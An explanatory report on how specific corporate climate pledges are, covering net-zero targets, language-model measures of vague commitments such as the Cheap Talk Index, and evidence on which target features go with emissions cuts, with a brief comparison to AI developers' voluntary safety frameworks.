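# Vague corporate climate and sustainability pledges and what they teach about AI safety commitments

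## What corporate climate pledges are and how they are made

A corporate climate pledge is a company's public, voluntary promise about its future greenhouse gas emissions. Companies make similar sustainability pledges about forests, water and packaging. Some pledges only state good intentions. A pledge with a number and a date, such as a promise to halve emissions by 2030, is called a target. Companies have set thousands of targets, mostly without being legally required to.

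### How the pledges spread

Most long-range pledges now aim at net zero, an idea companies took from climate science. Around 2009 several groups of scientists showed that how much the planet eventually warms depends largely on the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, so warming stops only when net emissions reach zero. In the Paris Agreement of 2015 governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C, to try to limit it to 1.5°C, and to balance emissions against removals in the second half of the century. In 2018 the IPCC, the UN's panel of climate scientists, reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C meant reaching net zero carbon dioxide emissions by mid-century. *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (Straub, Smit and colleagues, 2025) dates the surge of pledges by countries, companies and banks to the four years after that report.

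The Paris Agreement binds states, not companies, but many companies have set their own net-zero targets. Simon Dietz and Nikolaus Hastreiter, whose count is reproduced in klementoninvesting's *About those net zero targets*, found that 70 of roughly 2,000 large companies had long-term net-zero targets at the end of 2019, and more than 1,200 had them five years later. Growth then stopped. Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026) reports that 1,246 of the 1,957 listed companies it follows, or 64%, had such targets, up from 1,245 the year before. Nearly every large company in Japan and the UK has a net-zero target, compared with about half in the United States and 28% in China.

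The number of companies taking part in the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), the main body that checks corporate climate targets against climate science, is still growing. It rose from 116 in 2015 to 1,106 in 2020, and by the end of 2025, 12,353 companies either had an approved target or had promised to submit one (SBTi, 2026). This total has kept growing while pledging has levelled off among the largest companies because SBTi also admits small firms, and the newcomers are smaller and increasingly Asian. Of the 9,764 companies with approved targets, 4,299 were larger corporations, and the rest were small and medium-sized businesses or financial institutions.

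### Who asks for them

According to *Zeroing In On Net-Zero*, a law review article by Esty and de Arriba-Sellier on how these promises came to work as a kind of informal regulation, investors have pushed hardest for them. Pension funds and asset managers hold shares for decades, and they worry that oil fields and power plants may lose their value before the end of their working life. Larry Fink, the head of BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, called on companies to publish a plan for fitting their business to a net-zero economy. Investors also act together through coalitions such as Climate Action 100+, which publishes the *CA100+ Net Zero Company Benchmark Framework Assessments*. For these, outside research groups mark a company's climate disclosures as meeting all, some or none of the criteria.

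ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, mocked corporate climate goals in 2020 as a "beauty competition". The next year an activist hedge fund persuaded a majority of shareholders to elect three directors who promised to steer the company towards addressing climate change, and in 2022 ExxonMobil announced a net-zero pledge. The pledge covered only the company's own operations, not the fuel its customers burn. Esty and de Arriba-Sellier think investor pressure led to the pledge, and the timing fits, but the pledge's narrowness suggests that such pressure may achieve little.

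Pressure from customers is less visible. A company whose target includes its suppliers' emissions cannot meet it unless the suppliers cut theirs, so one large buyer's target can become a demand on hundreds of smaller firms. Campaign groups threaten bad publicity and boycotts, and some have helped write the rules. The conservation group WWF, for example, founded SBTi with the UN Global Compact, the World Resources Institute and CDP. CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, is a non-profit that sends companies a yearly questionnaire about their emissions and targets on behalf of investors and large buyers. Much of what researchers know about corporate targets comes from the answers. Some managers also set targets because they want to be seen as good citizens, or because they expect regulation and would rather act before it arrives.

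### The elements of a target

In October 2021 the drug maker AstraZeneca became one of the first companies to have a net-zero target approved by the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi). It promised to cut emissions from its own sites, vehicles and purchased energy by 98% from 2015 levels by 2026. For emissions from its suppliers and the use of its products, it promised cuts from 2019 levels of 50% by 2030 and 90% by 2045. It also promised to reach net zero by 2045.

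The 98%, 50% and 90% cuts are in total tonnes, so they are absolute targets. Many companies instead set intensity targets, for emissions per unit of output or revenue. Warming depends on total emissions, which can rise even when a company meets an intensity target. If a company cuts its intensity by 30% while its output grows by half, it emits 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 times as much as before, a rise of 5%. There is still a case for intensity targets, because an efficient steelmaker that takes orders from a dirtier rival will emit more itself while the industry emits less, and an absolute target would count that against it.

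The base year is the year against which a company measures its cut. AstraZeneca uses two, 2015 for its own emissions and 2019 for those of its suppliers and customers. The choice can matter as much as the percentage. Suppose a company emitted 100 tonnes in 2015 and 80 in 2019. A pledge to halve emissions by 2030 would allow it 50 tonnes with a 2015 base year and 40 with a 2019 one. An early base year also gives the company credit for cuts it made before announcing the target. That may be fair to a firm that started early, but outsiders then need its whole emissions history to know how much the promise still requires.

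Pledges also differ in which emissions they count. Companies sort their emissions using the Greenhouse Gas Protocol standard. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 covers emissions from the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions along the value chain, from suppliers' factories to customers' use of the product, and the standard divides it into fifteen categories. AstraZeneca's target includes all three scopes.

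Scope 3 accounts for most of the emissions of an oil company, a carmaker or an aircraft manufacturer, and it is the part that companies most often leave out of their pledges. *Emission Impossible* (2026), a study by the Conference Board, an American business research group, found that 82% of S&P 500 companies disclose scope 3 emissions, while 33% have an explicit target for reducing them. Esty and de Arriba-Sellier point out that methane, nitrous oxide and other gases make up over a quarter of greenhouse gas emissions, so a pledge about "carbon" alone may also leave out a substantial share.

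Almost none of the people who approve a 2045 deadline will still be working when it arrives, and a company could do nothing for twenty years without breaking its pledge. Investors and campaigners therefore ask for interim targets, which are earlier dates by which the company must have achieved part of what it pledged. AstraZeneca's are 2026 and 2030.

The last part of a pledge is the permitted means, or what a company may count towards its target. The company can change what it does, for example by replacing a gas boiler, redesigning a product or choosing another supplier. For electricity, it can buy renewable energy certificates, which are tradable claims to one megawatt-hour of renewable power each and are sold separately from the power itself. It can also buy offsets, which are credits for emissions that someone else has cut or removed. Many offsets pay for supposedly avoided emissions,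 such as those from a forest that is still standing, and buyers have to trust that the forest would otherwise have been lost. Esty and de Arriba-Sellier write that sellers have shown that carbon dioxide was removed from the air for fewer than 5% of offsets.

In the usual sense, a net-zero company cuts its emissions as far as possible and removes from the air as much as it still emits. The older phrase "carbon neutral" often meant making modest cuts and buying many offsets. The hard part is deciding how much a company may leave for removal. Esty and de Arriba-Sellier suggest, partly from an informal survey of corporate leaders and policymakers, that a cut of 60 to 80% with a rigorous offset programme might be accepted as serious in steel, cement or aviation, and that most other industries should expect to be held to about 95%. AstraZeneca's figures leave at most a tenth of its emissions for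 removal, and under SBTi's rules it cannot count offsets towards the cuts.

Amazon helped launch the Climate Pledge in 2019, and more than 300 companies had signed it by the time Esty and de Arriba-Sellier wrote. Signatories commit "to achieve net-zero annual carbon emissions by 2040", five years earlier than AstraZeneca's date. This commitment is not specific enough for an outsider to check, because it gives no base year, scopes, interim date, or division between cuts and offsets. Signatories also agree to report their emissions regularly and to use credible offsets for whatever remains, which helps a little, but the pledge does not limit how much may remain. A firm that cut emissions by 95% across its whole supply chain and a firm that cut emissions from its own buildings by a third and bought credits for the rest could both claim to have met the pledge. Some signatories have also set detailed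 targets of their own.

### Three places where a pledge can be empty

The Climate Pledge leaves a lot out of its terms. This kind of weakness is the easiest to spot because it is visible in the text, and it is common. Net Zero Tracker checks net-zero targets against seven minimum criteria, including an interim target and clarity about offsets. In 2026, it found that 11% of companies with such targets met all seven, up from 7% a year earlier. The criteria cover only what a company promises, so a company can meet all of them without cutting its emissions.

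Even when a pledge's terms are clear, the way emissions are measured can make it less meaningful. Companies calculate their own emissions, often from estimates, and the rules let them choose between methods. *Emission Impossible* reports that the median scope 2 emissions of S&P 500 companies fell by about 39% between 2021 and 2025 under a method that uses the average emissions of the local grid, and by about 59% under one that takes account of the contracts and certificates a company holds. A company could therefore miss a 50% reduction target under the first method and meet it under the second. Trellis reported in *Steeper corporate emissions cuts needed by 2030 to keep Paris Agreement alive* (2026) that researchers who examined 51 of the world's largest companies think certificates, carbon removals and bioenergy undercut corporate claims.

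A company may face no consequences for abandoning a pledge, even one with precise terms and honestly reported figures. Esty and de Arriba-Sellier expected companies that broke their pledges to face bad publicity, lost customers, falling share prices and sometimes lawsuits, but that depends on somebody noticing. Helen Tatlow, who leads the data work at Net Zero Tracker, argues in *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target* (2026) that companies announce targets with fanfare and later quietly revise, rescope or abandon them, with nothing like the accounting standards that govern financial reports. Outsiders often have trouble establishing a company's follow-through, meaning whether it did what it promised, whatever it reported.

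### Safety promises by AI companies

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which a developer of the most capable general-purpose AI models sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and what it will do if it finds them. In May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had agreed to publish one. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory agreed to define thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below them, and assess how close a model had come. It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if nothing could keep the risk below the thresholds. The organisations promised to report publicly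 on how they carried this out, except where doing so would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Wilhelm (2025), in *AI Policy Corner*, counted 20 signatories that April.

People compare these promises with climate pledges because they take a similar form. A company publicly promises to limit a harm that would fall largely on others. It chooses its own thresholds, does much of the testing itself, and may change its approach later, which the Seoul text allows if the company explains why. Wilhelm notes that some experts worry that the commitments are voluntary. When Computer Weekly, in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), asked the British government whether voluntary promises were enough, the department replied that the agreements "speak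 for themselves". Climate pledges are older. The first AI safety frameworks date from 2023, while the deadlines for many corporate climate targets have already passed.

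## Measuring how vague a pledge is

People at Net Zero Tracker read each company's target and compare it with a checklist. This is feasible when each company has one main target, but much harder for promises scattered through annual reports, because there are thousands of reports and they change every year. Researchers therefore train language models to find the climate promises in these reports and separate the vague ones from the detailed ones.

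### From paragraphs to an index

Most of this work uses ClimateBERT, a version of the small general-purpose language model DistilRoBERTa with further training on about two million paragraphs about climate. Half of these came from news articles and the rest from research abstracts and company reports. This training makes the model better at processing climate language, but to teach it what counts as a promise, researchers need examples that people have labelled.

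The labellers read paragraphs from company reports and decide whether each one concerns climate, whether it contains a commitment, and whether it is specific. The labelled sets are small. *Climate-Eval* (Kurfalı, Zahra and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for language models on climate text, lists 1,300 training paragraphs and 400 test paragraphs for the first two questions, and 1,000 and 320 for the third. The researchers train the model to match the labels, check it on the test paragraphs, and then run it over every paragraph of every report.

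The labels "commitment" and "specific" are both broader than their names suggest. Under the definitions reproduced in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Calamai, Balalau and Suchanek, 2025), a paragraph counts as a commitment if it contains targets for the future or actions the company has already taken. It counts as specific if it gives "clear, tangible, and firm-specific details" that bear on the company's operations, strategy or objectives. "We are committed to a sustainable future" would be a non-specific commitment, and "we will halve our scope 1 emissions from 2019 levels by 2030" a specific one. But "last year we replaced the boilers at our Leeds plant" would also count as a specific commitment, although it promises nothing. An outsider who wants to check a pledge needs its quantity, scope, date and method, and a paragraph can be labelled specific without giving any of them.

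The Cheap Talk Index is the number of non-specific commitment paragraphs divided by the number of all commitment paragraphs:

Cheap Talk Index = non-specific commitments ÷ all commitments

A report with 20 commitment paragraphs, 14 of them non-specific, scores 14 ÷ 20 = 0.70. Scores range from 0, when every commitment is specific, to 1, when none is. Because the index is a ratio, a report does not score worse merely for being long. The index does not measure ambition, so a report whose only commitment is a fully detailed promise to cut emissions by 1% scores 0.

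The name comes from economics, where cheap talk means claims that cost nothing to make and that nobody can verify. The index measures vagueness, which is not quite the same thing. A detailed promise is also cheap talk if nobody will enforce it, and a costless claim can still carry some information. *Demystifying Cheap Sustainability Talks* (2025) sets out a model in which investors are unsure both how profitable a firm will be and how green it is. When a firm makes a green claim, investors lower their estimate of its profits, and that penalty makes the claim partly believable.

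### Engagement and voluntary disclosure

Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *Cheap Talk in Corporate Climate Commitments*, applied the index to 14,584 annual reports for 2010 to 2020 from companies in the MSCI World, a stock index of about 1,500 larger firms in developed countries. In a summary for investors, they report that climate commitments rose by nearly 20% over the period, while non-specific commitments rose by almost 80% relative to specific ones. Among financial companies, commitments rose by more than 150% and cheap talk by more than 60%. These figures are growth rates, not levels, so an 80% rise could take a score from 0.20 to 0.36 or from 0.50 to 0.90.

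The researchers then asked whether companies that took part in three climate initiatives wrote less vaguely. The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) published recommendations in 2017 on what companies should tell investors about climate risk, and a company can support them just by declaring its support. SBTi approves a company's target, while the investors in Climate Action 100+ choose companies and press them directly.

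The table shows the difference in the Cheap Talk Index associated with each initiative, after adjustment for country, sector, year and the company's finances. The p-value, in brackets, is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. The figures come from the authors' slides on a pre-publication version, *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions*, not from the journal article.

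| | 2010–2020 | 2017–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by Climate Action 100+ | −0.036 (0.003) | −0.041 (0.001) |
| Supports the TCFD recommendations | +0.039 (0.018) | +0.025 (0.084) |
| Has a target with SBTi | +0.001 (0.94) | +0.001 (0.95) |

Companies under pressure from investors wrote a little more specifically, and companies that volunteered support for the TCFD disclosure scheme wrote a little more vaguely. The differences are small. A difference of 0.036 is less than one paragraph in a report with 20 commitment paragraphs. The TCFD result is also less secure than the headline finding suggests, because it weakens in the years when the recommendations existed. In their summary, Bingler and colleagues mention a slight fall in cheap talk a year after companies set targets through SBTi, but the fall reported in the slides is 0.003, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

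Bingler and colleagues conclude that engagement "compels" companies to give specific information, and advise policymakers to protect investors' rights for that reason. Their regressions cannot establish cause, because they compare companies in the same country, or in the same sector and year, and never compare a company with itself before and after investors approached it. Climate Action 100+ also concentrated on very large emitters, which may write more specifically whether or not investors press them. A later study of American companies, described below, found that pattern.

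*Measuring climate credibility?* (Chortareas, Kou and Ventouri, 2026) tested a related index, which divides a company's growth in emissions by how often its executives talked about climate the year before. The data covered 2,707 public firms from 2010 to 2021. When companies were compared within industries and years, a higher score went with a smaller share of bank debt, with a coefficient of −0.096. Controlling for each company's lasting characteristics, on the same observations, shrank the coefficient by about four-fifths to −0.018, which was not statistically significant. The study's outcome was borrowing, not vagueness, so the result does not carry over directly to the Cheap Talk Index. But the Cheap Talk Index results rest on the same kind of comparison as the −0.096 estimate, so they could also weaken under the stricter test.

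*Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?* (Hastreiter, 2025) provides more direct evidence on Climate Action 100+ itself. It uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares how companies changed when the coalition engaged them with how other companies changed. It found no evidence that the coalition improved climate disclosure or reduced emissions. Hastreiter did not measure vagueness with ClimateBERT, so both results could be correct. Engaged companies might write slightly more specific paragraphs without disclosing more overall. Even so, Hastreiter's design is much better suited to finding an effect, and the case that engagement made companies more specific is weak.

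An earlier paper, *Cheap talk and cherry-picking* (2022), gives some support to the case against voluntary disclosure. Bingler and colleagues used an earlier version of ClimateBERT to measure how much of the annual reports of more than 800 companies that supported the TCFD recommendations dealt with each of the task force's four subjects (governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets). They report that such disclosure rose by only about 1.9 percentage points between 2017 and 2020, while the task force estimated a rise of 6.0 points. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the task force looked at a wider group of companies and checked only whether each item was present.

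Most of the increase was in text about governance and risk management. Companies wrote little about strategy, or about metrics and targets, except in energy and utilities. A company can describe its board's climate committee without committing to any number, which may be why supporters of the scheme later scored as slightly vaguer. The paper calls this pattern cherry-picking and argues for mandatory rules. It points to France, where large financial institutions have had to report on climate risk since 2016 and where companies disclosed more, especially on strategy and on metrics and targets. One country is weak evidence for a general rule, and French companies may have differed before the law.

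### Vague language, emissions and bad press

If vague promises are a sign that a company does not mean them, its emissions should grow faster than those of its peers. Bingler and colleagues found no such link for total emissions from 2010 to 2020 (coefficient −0.017, p = 0.86), but they found a positive link from 2017 to 2020 (coefficient +0.32, p < 0.001). If the outcome is a growth rate, total emissions in the later period grew about three percentage points faster per year at a company that scored 0.10 higher on the index.

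The slides for the study sum this up as "Cheap talkers increase emissions more", but that holds only for the later years. This might be because many companies said little about climate before the Paris Agreement, and a score from two or three paragraphs is mostly noise. The result could also be an accident of four unusual years, the last of them the year of the pandemic. For scopes 1 and 2 alone, the link was weaker, at +0.07 in one version of the analysis and +0.13 in another, and only the second was statistically significant. The stronger result for total emissions depends on scope 3, and the data set includes estimates as well as figures that companies reported.

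Companies with worse environmental press also made vaguer commitments. The researchers scored each company's controversies by the severity, novelty and reach of environmental incidents recorded by RepRisk, a firm that logs negative news about companies. Companies with higher controversy scores had higher Cheap Talk Index scores (+0.15, p = 0.02). Companies with a high index also had slightly more controversy the following year, though that link was only marginally significant over the full period. Companies might respond to scandals with vague reassurances, or poor environmental management might lead to both vagueness and scandals. Both explanations could be true, and the regressions do not separate them.

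### Reading the target itself

Investors who want to know what a company promised need more than an index of vague paragraphs. *ClimateBERT-NetZero* (Schimanski, Bingler and colleagues, 2023) presents a version of the model trained to detect whether a passage contains a net-zero target, another reduction target or neither. The training data was about 3,500 labelled passages, many of them from Net Zero Tracker's collection of real targets. The model classified 96.6% of passages correctly, against 93.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo, a much larger general model of the time. The researchers also checked its output by hand on 300 sentences from sustainability reports and found that 98% were right.

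They then used a question-answering model to extract the terms of each target. For net-zero targets, it found the target year about 95% of the time. For other reduction targets, it found the percentage in 88% of cases, the target year in 84% and the base year in only 68%. The last figure is low partly because about one in six of the reduction targets did not state a base year. Without those passages, accuracy on the base year rose to 80%. This method comes closer than the Cheap Talk Index to what an outsider needs because it recovers the number and the date, but it does not extract which scopes a target covers or whether the company may count offsets.

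The same family of models can produce results far more favorable to companies. Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq (2025), in *Discourse vs emissions*, ran the ClimateBERT classifiers on one report from each of 828 companies listed in the United States. Most of the reports were published in 2023 or 2024. They found that 86.5% of the companies made explicit climate commitments and 77.6% were specific.

Much of the contrast with the Cheap Talk Index comes from how Hassani and colleagues classified companies. They called a report specific if more than 40% of its climate paragraphs were specific. A report with 11 vague climate paragraphs out of 20 would pass, since 45% are specific. The report that scored 0.70 above would fail. They also preferred sustainability reports, where companies put more of their climate detail, to annual reports.

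The preprint also has internal problems. A later section puts the share of companies with commitments at 70.3% and the highest rate of specificity, among the largest companies, at 38.9%, where the main results give 95.2%. The lower figures may be left over from an earlier set of thresholds. If so, the headline result depends heavily on the choice of thresholds. The preprint's written rule also labels a report "net zero" when only ordinary reduction targets pass the threshold. If the researchers applied it as written, many of the 76.2% of companies they credit with net-zero targets have only ordinary reduction targets. Net Zero Tracker found net-zero targets at about half of large American companies.

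The comparisons between groups of companies are more useful than the totals because the same thresholds apply to every company. Larger companies and heavier emitters were more specific. The share with specific disclosures rose from 66.3% among the companies with the lowest scope 1 emissions to 100% among those with the highest. The authors had expected the opposite because they thought heavy polluters would hide behind vague statements. The result also supports the doubt about Climate Action 100+, since the companies it chose would probably have looked specific anyway.

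The linguists Matteo Fuoli and Annika Beelitz studied how companies use the phrase "net zero" in more than 1,200 sustainability reports, published between 2020 and 2022 by companies in the Fortune Global 500, a list of the world's largest by revenue. According to the University of Birmingham's *Net zero pledges*, a summary of their 2025 article, the phrase appeared in the reports of nearly three-quarters of the companies, and many framed it as a "journey" or an "ambition". Financial firms often cited their membership of net-zero alliances while leaving their own strategy vague, and many oil and gas companies applied the phrase only to their direct emissions. Calling net zero a journey sets no deadline that a company could miss, but the same company may give a precise target elsewhere, so the metaphor alone does not show that its pledge is vague.

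### How far to trust the scores

All the ClimateBERT scores depend on a few thousand human judgements about what counts as specific, and people disagree about that. Calamai and colleagues re-examined 29 climate text data sets, including the ones for commitment and specificity, and found problems with the labels in 96% of them. They took 503 cases in which GPT-4o-mini, a general language model, disagreed with the human label. The human label was plainly wrong in 16.6% of these cases, and the passage was ambiguous in another 38.8%. These percentages cover only the disagreements, not all labels, but they show that a model can be marked wrong when its answer is right. In *Climate-Eval*, open models given at most five examples never scored above 0.71 for commitment or 0.79 for specificity. Bad labels may explain part of the gap between these scores and a perfect 1.

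Random labeling errors shrink the differences between companies' scores on the index. Suppose the model correctly labels 80% of specific paragraphs and 80% of vague ones. A report whose true score is 0.70 will score 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 on average, and one whose true score is 0.30 will score 0.38. The gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.24. This makes links harder to find, so the true associations could be larger than the published ones. Errors that follow a pattern are a bigger problem. If the model mistakes engineering jargon for specificity, heavy industry will look more candid than banking. Comparing companies within a sector, as Bingler and colleagues did, removes some of this problem.

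*Detecting Greenwashing* (2025), a survey of 61 works, found no data set of verified greenwashing, so no one has been able to test these models against proven deception. Researchers instead test whether the models agree with people's judgments of wording, but a company can mislead in precise language.

The score also depends on which document is analyzed. Bingler and colleagues used only annual reports, partly because companies face legal consequences for what they write there and partly because investors expect to find financially important information in them. Those are good reasons, but a company that sets out a detailed target in its sustainability report and gives it only two general sentences in its annual report will score as vague. This might explain why having a target with SBTi made no difference to the index.

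Companies may also learn to word their reports so that they appear less vague to the model. Bingler and colleagues prefer a language model to a list of keywords partly because research by Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang shows that companies adjust their wording when they expect algorithms to process it. But the ClimateBERT classifiers are free to download, so a company's communications staff could test a draft on them before publication and lower its vagueness score without making any promise more precise. If the company with 14 vague paragraphs out of 20 added 15 paragraphs about small projects it had already finished, its score would fall from 0.70 to 14 ÷ 35 = 0.40. Calamai and colleagues found that a simple method based on word frequencies did nearly as well as the trained models across their data sets, averaging 69 points out of 100 against 75 for DistilRoBERTa, the model underlying ClimateBERT.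 Changing a paragraph's words may therefore be enough to change its label.

The scores can lose their value even if companies don't intend it. Hassani and colleagues found that reports from very different companies read much alike, and suggest that companies copy their peers. They also tried to estimate companies' emissions from the classifiers' output, but concluded that this was not feasible because the reports were too similar. A company can't change a target's percentage or deadline by copying its peers' wording, and other researchers have compared those terms directly with what happened to emissions.

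## Which features of a pledge went with follow-through

Researchers who compare companies' targets with their emissions often start from a theory about individuals. The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham argued that people generally perform better with a specific, difficult goal than with a vague or easy one. According to this goal-setting theory, as Sun, Jia and Oliva (2025) describe it in *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance*, a goal makes people try harder and for longer. It also directs their attention to whatever helps them reach it, including knowledge they would otherwise have no reason to look for. The effect is stronger when people are committed to the goal, have the skills the task needs and get timely feedback.

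On this theory, "we will halve our emissions by 2030" should achieve more than "we are on a journey to sustainability", even if no outsider checks. Staff can work out each year how far they are from a 50% cut, which gives them the feedback the theory requires.

### Why companies may not respond as people do

A company's managers and staff have goals of their own. Managers whose pay depends on this year's profit have little reason to spend money on an emissions cut that will show up after they have left. Departments can also work against each other, as when a purchasing team that earns its bonus by finding low prices buys the dirtier steel that the sustainability team wants to avoid. Suppliers, who produce much of a company's scope 3 emissions, have their own goals too. Coordinating all these people takes skill that some companies lack. Sun and colleagues report that studies of goals in whole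 organisations have produced mixed results, unlike studies of individuals and small groups.

Cutting emissions is also complicated, and a target sets the amount to cut but not the method. Research on individuals suggests that difficult goals help less on complex tasks, and may not help at all if people have no good strategy.

The theory also assumes that people are committed to the goal. Outsiders cannot see whether a company is committed, and some firms set targets only because investors or campaigners press them to. In an experiment, a researcher can assign difficult goals at random, but companies choose their own, so a firm with a difficult target may differ in many other ways from a firm with an easy one.

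### Harder targets and completion

*The Effect of Target Difficulty on Target Completion* (Ioannou, Li and Serafeim, 2016) found that, among companies that reported carbon targets to CDP, those with more difficult targets completed a higher percentage of them. The supplement to Bolay and colleagues (2024) lists this percentage as a standard measure of progress, and SBTi has also used it.

If companies complete a larger share of more difficult targets, their actual cuts rise even faster than their completion rates. Suppose one company promises a 10% cut and achieves 8%, while another promises 40% and achieves 34%. The first has completed 80% of its target and the second 85%, but the second company's cut is more than four times as large. A higher completion rate for difficult targets may be surprising, since they are by definition harder to reach.

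Ioannou and his co-authors also found that the link was weaker where companies paid people for meeting their targets. Bonuses may make managers take easy targets seriously too, so difficulty makes less of a difference. Bonuses may also crowd out other reasons for making the effort. The link was stronger in high-pollution industries and for projects that needed more novel knowledge. The second of these results is what one would expect if difficult goals make people search for new methods.

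The percentage of a target completed is an awkward measure of follow-through because it can include cuts made before the pledge. Suppose a company announces in 2012 that it will cut emissions 30% by 2020 from a base year of 2000, and it has already cut them 18%. If progress counts from the base year, the target is 60% complete on the day of the announcement. An old base year can therefore make a target look both more demanding and more successful. Sun and colleagues raise the related objection that some firms choose targets they can finish within a year.

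A good record of hitting targets can be misleading. *Determinants and Consequences of ESG Target Difficulty in CEO Compensation Contracts* examines the environmental, social and governance (ESG) targets that American public companies disclosed in chief executives' pay contracts between 2006 and 2020. Firms that were more likely to meet these targets had worse results on workplace safety incidents and air emissions. The study treats a high chance of success as a sign of an easy target, so it could not have found that companies complete harder targets more often, as Ioannou and colleagues did. Both studies nevertheless associate harder targets with better outcomes. The pay study also found that socially responsible investors were more likely to invest in firms that met their targets, so some of them may be rewarding companies for setting easy targets.

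Later research on targets that had reached their deadline found that ambition did not predict failure. Companies therefore have little excuse for setting easy targets, though this result is weaker than the one from 2016.

### Absolute targets, ambition and time frame

Dahlmann and colleagues (2019), whose results Sun and colleagues summarise, measured the yearly percentage change in a company's total scope 1 and 2 emissions instead of completion. They used 3,982 yearly observations of 1,335 companies in 42 countries that had described their targets to CDP between 2010 and 2013. They adjusted for country, industry, year, size, profitability, debt and research spending.

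The table shows how each feature of a target was associated with that yearly change, in percentage points. A minus sign means emissions fell more or grew less.

| Feature of the company's targets | Difference in yearly emissions change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Has at least one absolute target | −2.18 | 0.035 |
| Each additional absolute target | −0.68 | 0.015 |
| Each additional intensity target | +0.75 | 0.019 |
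| Each additional percentage point of promised cut | −0.049 | 0.031 |
| Each additional year between base year and target year | −0.113 | 0.089 |

Most companies' emissions barely changed from year to year, so a difference of two percentage points a year is large. If it lasted ten years, a company with an absolute target would emit about 20% less than a similar company without one, but the data cover too few years to show whether it did. A company that promised a 40% cut instead of 20% would do about one percentage point better per year, and so would one whose target ran ten years longer.

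The result for time frame is the weakest of these, and it does not support the distant deadlines in net-zero pledges. The average target in the study ran for 7.5 years from its base year, and a 2050 pledge runs much longer.

The study found no consistent link between emissions and the scopes that a target covered. This is not surprising, because it counted only scope 1 and 2 emissions. A company could halve its suppliers' emissions without improving on this measure.

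The study is often cited for its finding that having a target made no difference to emissions. That finding is much less well supported than the findings in the table about how kinds of target differ. About 95% of the observations came from companies that had a target, which left only 196 from companies without one for comparison. The researchers also based this test on each company's estimated likelihood of having a target, which depended mostly on its size.

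The results also differ between companies that were cleaner than others in their industry and those that were dirtier. Among the cleaner companies, absolute targets went with a yearly change in emissions 3.5 points lower (p = 0.038), while ambition and time frame did not matter. Among the dirtier companies, intensity targets went with emissions growth 2.7 points higher (p = 0.049). Absolute targets showed no significant link in that group, and ambition and time frame showed one only at the looser 10% threshold. With this many comparisons, some are likely to reach significance by chance.

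The finding on ambition among dirtier companies resembles the stronger effect that Ioannou and colleagues found in high-pollution industries, though the first concerns firms that pollute more than their direct competitors and the second concerns whole industries. Both studies rely on what companies told CDP, so neither is a fully independent check on the other.

### The selection problem

The figures could arise even if the wording of a target had no effect. A manufacturer that has already signed contracts to close its coal boilers can safely announce a large absolute cut with a near date. A competitor that plans to double production will prefer an intensity target, since its total emissions are about to rise. Researchers who look at both companies five years later will find that the one with an absolute target cut its emissions and the other did not, even though the targets only reflected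 plans the companies already had.

Dahlmann and colleagues partly anticipated this by estimating which companies were likely to have any target and adjusting for that likelihood. But nearly all their companies had one, and the more important choice was between kinds of target. Their adjustment does not rule out that companies with falling emissions chose absolute targets. They treat the features of a target as signs of a company's underlying intention, and their results fit that reading well.

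Other evidence suggests that selection is common. Research summarised by Sun and colleagues found that firms that had already set and achieved ambitious targets were more likely to have SBTi approve a new one. Another group noticed that companies had reached many targets within a year of SBTi approving them, and asked whether the scheme had "inspired rapid action or rewarded historical achievement". *Firm Commitments* (Bolton and Kacperczyk, 2021) found that companies reduced their emissions further after making commitments, but a company that was already cutting might have done so anyway.

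Government policy can also produce the pattern. Aldy, an economist at Harvard, and his co-authors show that corporate targets often mirror government goals. If a country plans to close its coal plants by 2030, an electricity company there might adopt an absolute target for 2030 and then meet it because the law requires the closures. Aldy and his co-authors also found substantial omissions in CDP's data, especially in recent years, and the literature relies heavily on those data.

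A better test is a difference-in-differences design, like the one Hastreiter used on Climate Action 100+. Sun and colleagues applied this design to SBTi-approved targets and found no significant improvement overall, though a small group of early adopters improved after four or five years. The design cannot fully account for companies that set targets based on what they already plan to do.

How much selection matters depends on who is using the evidence. An investor who wants to guess which companies will cut emissions only needs absolute and ambitious targets to tend to come from companies that mean them. A regulator or campaign group that wants every company to adopt such targets needs the wording itself to affect whether companies follow through. If it doesn't, companies that never intended to cut will write better targets and then miss them. Precise targets would still make the misses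 easier to spot, but as more companies adopted them under pressure, investors could infer less about what any company intended.

### A forest pledge with a map and a ban

Studies of emissions depend on figures that companies supply, but forest clearance is visible from space, which makes it easier to check what a company's promise achieved.

In 2006 Greenpeace campaigned against soy grown on cleared rainforest land, and soy traders faced boycotts. The traders that bought about 90% of the Amazon's soy responded with the Amazon Soy Moratorium, a promise not to buy or finance soy from newly deforested land. They settled on July 2008 as the cut-off date. According to Associated Press' *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land* (2026), satellite images and the government's farm registry showed which farms had cleared forest after that date, traders had to stop buying from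 those farms, and independent auditors reviewed the traders' supplier lists every year. After several short extensions, the parties renewed the agreement in 2016 without an end date.

The moratorium was stricter than Brazilian law. It shut out soy from any newly cleared land, whereas the law lets farmers in the Amazon clear up to 20% of their land (Sá Pessoa, 2026, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws*).

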